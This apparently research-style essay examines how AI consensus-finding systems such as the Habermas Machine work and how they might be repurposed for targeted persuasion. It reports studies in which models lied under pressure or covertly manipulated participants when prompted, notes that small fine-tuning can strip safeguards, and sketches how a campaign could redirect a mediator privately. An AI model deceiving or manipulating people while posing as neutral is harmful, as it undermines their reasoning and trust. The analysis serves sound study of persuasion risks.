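# Retraining consensus-finding AI models for targeted persuasion

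## What consensus models are, and what turning one to persuasion would mean

A consensus model is an AI system that reads the written opinions of a group and produces a short statement meant to win the group's endorsement. Researchers at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) built the first one in 2022 and a successor, the Habermas Machine, in 2024. Both mediate between people who disagree about a policy. Each person writes a paragraph, and the system searches for wording that most or all of them can accept. The same technology might also help a campaigner persuade a particular audience to adopt a view the campaigner already holds. Nobody has established how hard it would be to retrain a consensus model for this purpose, and the relevant evidence is spread across research on mediation, persuasion and the safety training of AI models.

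*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the first consensus model, includes an example of its output. Five people in Britain were asked whether the government should subsidise house prices. One thought it depended on the budget and on priorities such as the health service. Three were in favour, two of them only for buyers in employment. The fourth participant was opposed, arguing that prices settle on their own and that state help would weaken the incentive to work and save. The model produced a statement that began "We believe that the government should subsidize house prices" and then repeated the third participant's paragraph almost word for word. Given the same five opinions, the same underlying model, with instructions but no training for the task, had answered with an unqualified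 no.

Suppose a housing campaign gets hold of the system. Three of the five people already agree with it, so it has little use for a joint statement. It wants to win over the two holdouts, and it has a paragraph from each explaining their objections. It could draft a message to the first person arguing that subsidies need not compete with hospitals, and one to the fourth presenting subsidies as a reward for saving. Unlike the mediator, which succeeds when a statement suits the opinions people hold, the campaign succeeds only if it changes the holdouts' opinions.

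### The parts of the system

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text and writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data, which changes the weights and so the behaviour. Bakker and colleagues started from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model, and fine-tuned it on consensus statements that participants had rated as well written. This produced their generative model, which writes candidate statements.

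A reward model outputs a score rather than prose. In a consensus model, the reward model is personalised. It takes a question, one person's written opinion and a candidate statement, and estimates how much that person would agree with the statement. The system generates many candidates, scores each one for every member of the group, and combines the scores to pick a winner. The personalised reward model is the component that would most interest a campaigner, because it can estimate from a paragraph someone has written which wording that person will like.

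There are two ways to change what such a system does. One is to give it new instructions. A prompt is the text a model receives as input, and a system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's words, usually out of the user's sight. Rewriting the system prompt takes minutes and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues, several of whom helped make the Habermas Machine, point out that one could also build such a machine from ordinary chatbots with suitable prompts. Whoever runs a system built that way could redirect it by editing the prompts.

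The other way is to retrain the model, which requires access to its weights. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can control who fine-tunes the model and for what. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and anyone with the hardware can retrain it. Developers try to build safeguards into such models, but according to the *Second Key Update* to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them.

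### Persuasion and manipulation

Whether there would be anything wrong with the campaign's messages depends a good deal on how they work. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) base their account on this idea in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. (Michael Henry Tessler, who helped to build both consensus models, is a co-author.) The paper defines persuasion as any influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which relies on threats and other incentives that people cannot resist, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances.

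They further divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion means trying to convince people with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation means trying to convince them by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their own decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. The campaign is persuading rationally if it gives the fourth participant an accurate account of a scheme that tops up working buyers' savings. Exploiting that person's fear of being the only one in the street to object would be manipulation, even if the rest of the street really does approve.

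El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation causes process harm by bypassing or overriding a person's reasoning, which is wrong whatever the person ends up believing. Outcome harm comes from the result, and rational persuasion can cause it too. For example, someone might follow excellent advice and give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. They concentrate on process harm partly because outcomes depend so heavily on context. This focus is also practical for a converted consensus model, because an examiner can judge the campaign's messages without first deciding whether housing subsidies are good policy.

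It also means that tailoring a message to what the sender knows about the recipient doesn't automatically count as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues find little inherent process harm in personalisation. Choosing reasons that matter to the listener can be part of arguing well, as when someone who wants a smaller carbon footprint hears the case for flying less. They worry that personalisation makes manipulation more effective, because fearmongering works better on a person known to be anxious. So it would be acceptable for a system that has read the fourth participant's paragraph to talk about thrift, but wrong for it to use the paragraph to find a vulnerability.

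El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite the medical evidence and shame the client in the same session. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines manipulation differently, by the target's lack of full awareness or understanding, and reports that researchers disagree about how to tell it from legitimate influence. The two definitions can classify the same message differently. A true and relevant argument from a concealed sponsor fits El-Sayed and colleagues' wording for rational persuasion, but its reader does not know who is trying to persuade them or why. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the 2024 account, describes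 rational persuasion as relying on transparent goals. By that standard, a converted consensus model that still passed for a neutral mediator would not be using rational persuasion, even if everything it wrote were true. This seems the right standard for a mediator, because people share their opinions with it on the understanding that it favours nobody.

Akbulut and colleagues also tried to measure the difference. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, some participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while a control group read one-sided information cards. The conversations were of two kinds, which differed only in the system prompt. Both prompts gave the model a covert goal, but one told it to use specific manipulative cues, while the other did not mention the cues and told it not to invent misinformation or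 deceive. The model did manipulate when told to, and it could shift both beliefs and behaviour. But the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how successfully it influenced people. A campaign that turns to manipulation therefore cannot count on becoming more convincing, and a test that counts manipulative cues will not show how many people a system persuades.

### Honesty and accuracy

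A persuader can also say things that are false, and everyday talk of "truthfulness" doesn't distinguish dishonesty from error. *Truthful AI* (2021) separates them for AI systems by defining an honest system as one that states only what it believes, and a truthful system as one that states only, or almost only, what is true. An honest system with bad information can therefore still make false statements.

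Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to factual questions when nothing in the situation pushes it towards a falsehood. They count a model as lying if it asserts something that differs from its belief and intends the receiver to accept it as true, and as inaccurate if the belief itself is false. To test for lying, they placed models in situations that reward a false statement, then asked about the same fact neutrally and compared the two answers.

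Across 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). Those models have long since been replaced, so their scores no longer matter much. But the pattern is still a useful warning against treating a high score on a test of facts as evidence that a model will report those facts when it has a reason not to.

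This definition of lying leaves two gaps for a persuasion campaign. First, it covers only explicit falsehoods, so a message that lists every benefit of housing subsidies but omits their cost would pass. El-Sayed and colleagues, by contrast, list cherry-picking among the features that contribute to AI persuasion. Second, it excludes claims about which the model has no settled belief, which Ren and colleagues record separately from lies. An invented figure for house prices in a small town may well be such a claim. Presenting a factual claim as evidence when nothing available to the model supports it is fabrication. A useful honesty constraint must cover fabrication and misleading selection as well as lies, whether it comes from training, instructions or the process around the model.

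Consensus models have less protection against inaccuracy than one might expect. Bakker and colleagues did not fine-tune theirs for factual accuracy. They reviewed its statements manually and found them broadly accurate, but cautioned that some could mislead or contain false information. They judged the model by agreement, explaining that a good summary depends on the facts, whereas a consensus statement depends on the opinions of the people in the group. Even by that standard, the housing statement is slightly inaccurate, because its "we" includes a participant who had said no.

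### What the makers warned of in 2022

Bakker and colleagues stress in their introduction that they did not train the model to adopt an opinion or to persuade anyone of a particular view. They repeat this in a later section, "Misuse for persuasion", but warn that language models could be used for persuasion in politics, the media or advertising, and that a system able to win people over to a viewpoint could learn to argue in a manipulative or coercive way. They considered mitigations to be an important part of any research on the topic.

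They did not test any of this, so the warning is evidence that the builders found the risk plausible, but not of how large it is. Later work on mediation has mostly repeated the warning in the same form. *CC-Mediation* (2026) describes a model trained to judge when and how to intervene in conflicts between people of different cultures, and notes that someone could in principle repurpose such a model against the interests of the person it addresses. Tessler and colleagues state the concern as a rule that AI should never manipulate participants into agreement, and add that one-to-one coaching is riskier because it builds rapport.

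A model can change people's views even if it has no view of its own and nobody trained it to persuade. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that in the Habermas Machine experiments, which had 5,734 participants, people often updated their views after deliberating and converged on a shared position. This is not wrong in itself, since deliberation exists to let people change their minds, and Tessler and colleagues report that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular viewpoint.

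*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) gives more cause for unease. In its experiments, groups decided how to divide money among charities, some with a language model as facilitator. The facilitator did not significantly increase consensus, which was already high without it, but it did change how the money was distributed. In the transcripts, the model often repeated outlying proposals in its summaries and presented them more formally, which may explain the change. Nobody had chosen the direction of that change, though, and a model that influences people by accident may not be much good at moving them toward a position a campaigner has chosen.

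### What the answer depends on

The housing campaign's success depends partly on the system's existing personalised reward model, which predicts what statements the two holdouts would endorse. But people can endorse a statement without changing their opinion, so a model that predicts agreement may not predict persuasion well.

The difficulty of turning a consensus model to persuasion also depends on what keeps the system honest and how hard that is to remove. Some of the restraint may come from the model's weights, some from the system prompt, and some from the setting, where five people read the same statement and any of them can object. A campaign can remove that last check while spending nothing, by sending each message privately to one reader. Changing the prompt is also nearly free, but retraining requires data, computing power and access to the weights.

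Researchers usually measure persuasion as the change in people's stated opinion, in percentage points, compared with a control group. In one experiment tabulated by Bengio and colleagues, with 25,982 participants, static messages from language models moved opinion on policy issues by about 9 points, compared with 8 for human messages. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found only limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation outside the laboratory was widespread, or effective compared with what people write themselves. So converting a consensus model might take few resources and still give the campaign very little extra influence. The campaign could simply tell an ordinary chatbot to argue for housing subsidies, so a converted consensus model is a special worry only to the extent that it would persuade people better than that chatbot.

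## How a consensus model picks the statement a group will endorse

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, a consensus model has a component trained to predict how a particular person will react to a particular text, and it uses those predictions to choose which statement the group sees. DeepMind's two systems make the predictions in much the same way but combine them differently, and experimental results differ on how much the predictions contribute.

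### From opinions to a statement

Bakker and colleagues wrote 152 political questions by hand, used Chinchilla to generate thousands more in the same style, and removed any that seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory answers. That left 2,922 questions. They then recruited 3,211 people in Britain and sorted them into 746 groups of four or five.

In each round, each member of a group wrote a short paragraph on the same question. The generative model used the question and the paragraphs to produce 16 candidate statements. The reward model then scored every candidate once for each person, which makes 80 predictions for a group of five. A formula combined each candidate's five scores into one, and the system showed the group the candidate with the highest combined score. Participants rated their agreement with the statement and its quality on seven-point scales.

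The reward model scores a statement for one person at a time and never receives the rest of the group's opinions. Only the formula combines these scores for the group. In the housing example, the model would score a statement against the fourth participant's objection to subsidies without any information about the three supporters.

Both models learned from participants' ratings. The researchers trained the generative model only on statements with an average quality rating of at least 6. They ignored the agreement ratings at this stage because they wanted candidates that took a variety of positions for the reward model to choose among. The reward model learned to predict which of two statements a participant preferred, given that person's opinion. Each participant had rated six statements, which gave up to 15 pairs. The researchers then used the improved system to produce new statements,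 collected new ratings and trained both models again.

The study cost about £46,000. Participants earned £15 an hour on average for sessions of 45 minutes to an hour, so their pay would account for most or all of that sum. The figure presumably excludes computing costs.

### Turning five scores into one

To combine the scores, Bakker and colleagues borrowed a family of formulas from welfare economics, where they serve to judge how well off a whole society is. The family is called isoelastic, and a single number, α, distinguishes its members:

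$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\cdots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i, n is the number of people, and α sets how heavily the formula penalises inequality between them. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average, which the researchers call utilitarian. As α grows, low scores count for more, until at infinity only the lowest score matters. They call this extreme Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for choosing the arrangement that is best for whoever ends up worst off. (The formula breaks down at exactly α = 1, where the geometric mean takes its place.)

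Suppose four people would rate one statement 7 and a fifth would rate it 2, while all five would rate a blander statement 5. The bland statement scores 5 whatever the value of α. The divisive one scores 6 at α = 0, which is the plain average, about 5.4 at α = 1, about 4.7 at α = 2 and 2 at the Rawlsian extreme, so it loses to the bland statement once α reaches 2. The formula is separate from both neural networks, so an operator can change it without retraining either.

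Bakker and colleagues compared the average, product and worst-off formulas in a separate experiment and found that the choice made no reliable difference to the average rating or the lowest rating in the group. They suggest that the statement with the best average already took account of the dissenters. The 16 candidates may also be too alike, since they come from the same generator, for the formulas to pick different ones often. Anyone who expects a new formula to produce noticeably different statements should first check what candidates the generator produces.

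### What the 2022 experiments found

Participants preferred the full system's statements to those of a Chinchilla model that was prompted but not fine-tuned more than 70% of the time. They also preferred them to statements from the same fine-tuned generator without reranking, but by a smaller margin. In the researchers' regression on agreement ratings, fine-tuning the generator had a coefficient of 0.40 and reranking added another 0.12, so most of the gain measured in 2022 came from writing better statements rather than choosing better among them.

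When people rated the model's statements alongside the opinions the rest of their group had written, they also scored their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time. This is a fairly weak test, since nobody had written those opinions to win agreement. A more useful result is that in 40.8% of rounds on questions that split the group, the system produced at least one statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

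Bakker and colleagues tested whether the system responds to the particular people in a group or just writes statements that most people like. They silently withheld one or two of the five opinions from the generator and compared the ratings afterwards. People whose opinions were withheld agreed with the statement less, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), though their quality ratings barely differed. This is good evidence that the statements depend on the particular opinions the generator receives.

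However, half a point is not a large effect. It may understate how much a person's written opinion matters, because in about half of all rounds everyone was already on the same side, so an excluded person often had a like-minded group member whose opinion was included. But the statements clearly kept much of their appeal for people whose opinions had not been used to write them. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly why people preferred the statements, which also received more of the highest quality ratings and may simply have been better written.

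### How the Habermas Machine counts votes

The successor system keeps this design but replaces the formula with an election. As *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes, its generative model is again a fine-tuned Chinchilla, and its personalised reward model is a version of Chinchilla one-fiftieth the size, with 1.4 billion parameters. The reward model learned from participants' rankings through a standard statistical model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers statement A to statement B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

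$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and a gap of one point raises it to 73%.

The generative model writes 16 candidates, and the reward model's scores predict how each participant would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as ballots under the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting. The method compares candidates two at a time, counting how many ballots place one above the other, and a candidate that beats every rival wins. If there is no such candidate, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method traces chains of victories between candidates and rates each chain by its narrowest victory. It then picks the candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. Near-identical candidates do not split the vote, which is useful when one model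 has written all of them.

Tessler and colleagues give two reasons why rankings might be preferable to the 2022 formula, which averages scores. Averaging assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, which is questionable, and it may reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike a statement.

The simulated election only produces a shortlist. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers participants' preferences instead of asking for them, and that participants then rank the top four statements themselves.

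The group then criticises the winning statement in writing, and the system generates revised statements using those critiques as extra input. The participants vote again, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Participants chose the revised version about two times in three. People might have favoured a later statement just because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran a control experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but only some of the revised statements drew on them. The statements that drew on the critiques still ranked higher.

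### What the Habermas Machine did to people's views

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants still chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people agreed with them more even after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though no fairer as summaries. No professional mediators took part, so the result is only weak evidence about how the machine compares with them.

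The researchers also tested whether groups became less divided by having participants rate their agreement with a plain position, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after the discussions. Each group's agreement score is the gap between the percentage on one side and the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. The score rose by about 8 points on average. One person switching sides in a group of five changes it by 40 points, so this is roughly one net switch for every five groups. In the first of three main cohorts, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

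Reading other people's opinions did not have this effect. When another 372 people rated one another's paragraphs without mediation, their group agreement did not change, so something about the mediated process brought people's views closer together. The AI may not have been the cause, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won. The researchers suspect the cause was the format, caucus mediation, in which a mediator deals with each person privately and then proposes something to everyone.

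To test whether the system pushes opinions in a particular direction, the researchers converted opinions and statements into numerical representations of their meaning and measured where each fell on a line between "agree" and "disagree". People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques raised their weight above their share of the group. Participants still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but groups whose statements leaned further towards the majority did not show more of this movement.

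A second test used a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population, in which every group discussed the same nine questions. The researchers found some evidence that opinion moved the same way across groups on five of them. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. A slanted model could produce this pattern, so the researchers checked whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side moved further in that direction. They found no significant relationship (p = 0.15). This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the estimated relationship was positive and the test only measured which side a statement fell on. It could miss a statement that influences people through what it emphasises or leaves out.

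### Which part does the work

Tessler and colleagues concluded from experiments that removed components of the Habermas Machine that the simulated election, meaning the reward model and the vote count together, contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. In the 2022 system, fine-tuning the generator mattered more than reranking. The newer reward model was trained on more data, from 2,473 people rather than 1,524, which may partly explain the difference, but the two systems differ in too many ways to be sure.

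In 2024, Tessler and colleagues also compared their system with a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's most advanced models, and found evidence that their older, much smaller, fine-tuned system did better. They attribute the reward model's advantage mainly to its training on human preferences for this specific task. Gemini 1.5 Pro is long out of date, so the comparison cannot show that a specialised reward model is still necessary. But it does suggest that data on how people reacted to statements can compensate for a much smaller model size. DeepMind has published its questions and the human feedback it used, so anyone building a new reward model could start with that data.

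More recent evidence supports this, with an important limit. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well different models predict people's ratings of AI-written summaries of public opinion. Its 4,500 annotators each wrote an opinion on one of ten questions and then judged a summary. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on 80% of these judgments and tested it on the rest. Its predictions of how well a summary reflected the annotator's own perspective had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the real ratings, compared with 0.37 for the best prompted model, GPT-5 with five worked examples. For whether the annotator would approve of policymakers using the summary, the correlations were 0.38 for the small model and about 0.31 for the best prompted ones.

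On two questions outside the original ten, about phones in schools and flexible working, the small model's correlations fell to 0.20 and 0.23. Fine-tuning the much larger GPT-4.1 on the same data did not fix this. A prompted general model might lose less accuracy because it never specialised in the original topics. Bakker and colleagues found that their system did about as well on unfamiliar topics as on familiar ones, but they measured preferences for finished statements, and a model can write well on a new topic without predicting individuals' views accurately. A reward model trained on other issues would therefore probably make weaker predictions on a campaign's own issue.

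### Systems without special training

Developers now often skip the fine-tuning and give instructions to a general-purpose model. In *From Divergence to Consensus*, Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles (2025) did this with three models, which proposed compromises in a group chat and revised them when participants objected. ChatGPT 4.0 needed the fewest attempts. The study scored proposals by how closely their text resembled participants' opinions, but people can disagree with a statement that resembles their opinion.

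Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, went further and handed most of the deliberation to AI. On their public platform, an AI agent interviews each user, writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements other agents propose. The Schulze method then uses these rankings to pick the winner. The researchers, who include Michiel Bakker, compared this arrangement with nine alternatives on ten deliberations. Two language models estimated whether each user would feel better represented by a given statement or by one that a general model wrote in a single attempt.

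The platform's own method won 62% of the clear verdicts from one judge and 93% from the other. The researchers also tried a version closer to the Habermas Machine, in which one model wrote 15 varied candidates and the agents only ranked them. It won 24% and 36%, so ranking candidates did not by itself improve on a single attempt. These results are tentative because no human rated the statements and the judges sometimes disagreed sharply. For example, a single attempt with an instruction to be specific won 26% of verdicts from one judge and 87% from the other.

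*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that elections help automatically. It ran a rebuilt version of the Habermas Machine on small open-weight models with 1 to 50 candidate statements, and adding candidates did not clearly improve an automatic score. The models may have predicted preferences too poorly for more candidates to help, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

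General models may also make people seem more alike than they are. In one Habermolt deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) simulated the discussions of 100 human groups that had worked on a logic puzzle, replacing each member with an AI agent that started from that person's answer. After unblinding the results, Shao ran two follow-up analyses that made the people and the agents more comparable. In both, the simulated groups reached full consensus more often than the real ones, by 34 to 44 percentage points. The finding applies only indirectly to the Habermas Machine, which predicts rankings and does not simulate conversations. But a campaign that tested its messages on simulated voters could easily become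 too optimistic about them.

None of these experiments compared a fine-tuned consensus model with a current general-purpose model with real groups, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning is still worthwhile.

### Agreement and deliberation

Some critics think that these systems pursue the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Jürgen Habermas, after whom the machine is named, treats consensus as a precondition for the discourse that should guide deliberation, and does not argue that deliberation should be organised to produce it. A system that optimises for consensus may then conflict with people's freedom to reason together on their own terms. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's objective, training data and aggregation method all reflect a particular view of what deliberation is for. *Computation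 and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts that the findings are statistically sound but calls for AI to strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation.

Tessler and colleagues, who developed the machine, anticipated part of this objection in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They argue that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse one they don't fully agree with because they think it came from a fair process. Common ground, they add, can consist of things people accept for the sake of the conversation, including a clear account of where they disagree. They also concede that private mediation may do little to build trust or empathy between participants.

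The reply describes what a consensus statement could be better than it describes what the system learned to produce. Participants ranked statements by how much they agreed with them, and the endorsement question was also about personal agreement. The reward model learned from those rankings, so it has no separate way to identify a statement that people reject but consider a fair account of their dispute. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group can agree on something false.

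AI can also support deliberation without seeking agreement. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) tested a non-directive chatbot that helped people think through their own views before joining a small group. In an experiment with 1,173 Americans, groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, according to a standard index that covers things like justifying claims and respecting counterarguments. The improvement was modest, at 0.31 standard deviations over groups that had done no preparation and 0.27 over groups that had reflected unaided.

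## From a whole group's approval to one audience's change of mind

Campaigners as well as mediators could use much of a consensus model. But the model predicts agreement, and a campaigner needs to predict how far a message will change people's opinions. That requires data that the makers of consensus models had no reason to collect.

### The two objectives

A consensus model looks for the statement *s* with the highest value of

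$$W\big(\hat u_1(s),\hat u_2(s),\ldots,\hat u_n(s)\big)$$

Here ûᵢ(s) is person i's predicted agreement with the statement, and W is the aggregation rule, such as an average or a vote count.

For persuasion, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, borrow the idea of a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender has a preferred conclusion and tries to maximise

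$$\mu_T-\mu_0$$

where μ₀ is the probability the receiver gives that conclusion at the start and μ_T is the probability after the last of T messages. In their main experiments, one language model plays a prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and another plays a juror. If the juror starts out 10% convinced and ends up 60% convinced, the prosecutor scores 0.5.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses a similar measure for arguments about contested claims. The receiver chooses one of seven stances, and the sender's reward is the improvement over what the receiver's earlier belief would have produced.

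The persuasion objective differs from the consensus objective in two ways. First, somebody has to choose the conclusion in advance, whereas a consensus model takes its position from the group. Second, the persuasion objective subtracts the audience's starting belief. Three enthusiastic supporters can add a great deal to a consensus score but almost nothing to a persuasion score, because their beliefs have little room to move further.

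The sender–receiver game comes from Bayesian persuasion, a theory Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. The sender commits to a rule for what information to reveal, and the receiver knows the rule and updates rationally, so the receiver's possible later beliefs must average out to the starting belief. Suppose a reader gives housing subsidies a 30% chance of working and will sign a petition if that estimate reaches 50%. A sender could disclose information so that the estimate rises to 50% six times out of ten and drops to zero the other four. The average belief is still 30%, but the chance of a signature goes from zero to 60%.

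So no sender can push a fully rational, fully informed reader in one direction on average. If a system learns to produce large average shifts, either the evidence must happen to favour its side in the cases it argues, or it must be exploiting something the theory rules out, such as readers who make too little allowance for its motives. A converted consensus model might persuade such readers effectively if they still took it for a neutral mediator.

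### A worked example

Suppose three people support a housing subsidy and two oppose it, and a consensus model has three candidate statements: (A) in favor of a subsidy for working buyers with a firm limit on its cost, (B) in favor of a generous subsidy for everyone, and (C) that subsidies waste money and discourage saving. The numbers below are invented. Agreement runs from 1 to 7, and the last column gives the average change in the opponents' support for the policy on a 100-point scale.

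| Statement | Supporters' agreement | Opponents' agreement | Group mean | Lowest score | Opponents' mean | Opponents' shift toward the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 4 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.5 | +6 |
| B | 7, 7, 7 | 2, 2 | 5.0 | 2 | 2.0 | −1 |
| C | 2, 2, 2 | 7, 7 | 4.0 | 2 | 7.0 | −4 |

B wins on the group mean. It would also win the Habermas Machine's simulated election, since three of the five people prefer it to each alternative. A wins if the aggregation rule is based only on the least satisfied person.

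A campaigner might try to convert the system by counting only the two opponents. This is a small change, since Tessler and colleagues describe the aggregation rule as adjustable, for example to amplify minority voices. But it makes C the winner, and C only repeats what the opponents already think, so the campaign would be sending them an argument against its own policy.

A persuader should choose A, the compromise, because it produces the only positive shift. The worst-off rule also chose A, but the match is a coincidence of these numbers. Suppose the opponents disliked B just as much but found one of its arguments hard to dismiss, so that B moved them by +8. The persuader should now choose B, even though no agreement score in the table has changed. No aggregation rule could reflect this difference, because aggregation rules use only agreement scores.

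A less crude conversion would consider only statements that favour the policy and rank them by the opponents' predicted agreement. That removes C and puts A ahead of B, which is the right answer in the original table. The personalised reward model would not need retraining. Whether this would work in practice depends on how closely people's agreement with a message matches how much it changes their minds.

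### Agreement is a rough guide to movement

The Habermas Machine experiments measured both whether participants preferred the group's statement to their own and whether their views changed. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports that in 66.6% of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current perspective better than their own original opinion. But they reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds, and said they had moved closer to the group in only 30.1%. Because 66.6% and 60.3% add up to more than 100%, participants must have preferred the group's statement while reporting no change of view in at least 26.9% of rounds.

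However, the more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected the other group members' initial views. The researchers suggest that finding a good statement of common ground allowed people to change their positions. The causation could also run the other way, since someone already moving toward the group's view will find its statement easier to endorse.

An AI's wording can also increase goodwill between people without changing their politics. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Their positions on policy stayed the same, but the assistant was not meant to change them, so the result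 is not evidence that AI fails at persuasion.

*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of research on campaign messages, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought messages were and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. That accounts for about 17% of the variation. The correlation may exaggerate how useful such ratings are for choosing between messages, because such studies often compare people rather than messages. Someone who already likes a policy will tend to praise any argument for it, which creates a correlation even if the argument changes nobody's mind. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* similarly notes that, in earlier research, favourable views of a message often go with persuasion, but making people like a message more does not necessarily change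 their attitudes.

A little evidence supports compromise messages like statement A. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) examined r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes it. Commenters were more likely to earn a delta if the values they had expressed in other threads were close to the poster's. The association was small, and commenters choose whom to answer, so it doesn't show that imitating a reader's values would make a message more persuasive.

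Predicted agreement is therefore probably only a weak guide to which messages will persuade. Professional judgment may not help much either. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked people who work in politics and members of the public to predict the effects of 172 campaign messages, and both groups did barely better than chance. A campaign can't simply have its consultants label the training data, though a model that predicted even moderately well would be very valuable to the campaign.

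### What carries over

The generative model's main skill is useful to both a mediator and a persuader. It has learned to restate a position in terms that people on the other side can accept, and in the Habermas Machine it also revises its draft when someone objects. A canvasser does much the same. The skill does not require a very large model. Bakker and colleagues found that a 1.4-billion-parameter version of their system, trained on the output of their larger model, did better than prompted models with 70 billion parameters.

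The Habermas Machine's output is also easy to change. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* notes that, with a different prompt, the system could describe where a group disagrees instead of writing a consensus statement.

The closest published use of common ground for a one-sided purpose comes from public health. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024) had six language models answer worries about vaccines by building on an unrelated opinion. In one example, a reply about side effects appeals to the reader's strong support for the military. A good reply had to answer the worry in a way that promoted vaccination or encouraged people to talk to health professionals. It also had to accept the opinion as true, link it meaningfully to the answer, and use it to strengthen the answer.

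The models could generally do this. The researchers inspected 700 replies written without detailed guidelines and found 21 clear failures, mostly cases where the model posed as a human. The full collection contains 22,400 replies. Human annotators compared pairs of them, and in the test set they agreed on which was better tailored 73.2% of the time.

But the annotators were judging how well the replies were tailored. The recipients were hypothetical, with opinions taken from survey questions that GPT-4 had reworded as statements and vaccine worries that GPT-4 had written. The experiment shows that general-purpose models can connect an argument to a reader's beliefs, but not that anyone became more willing to get vaccinated.

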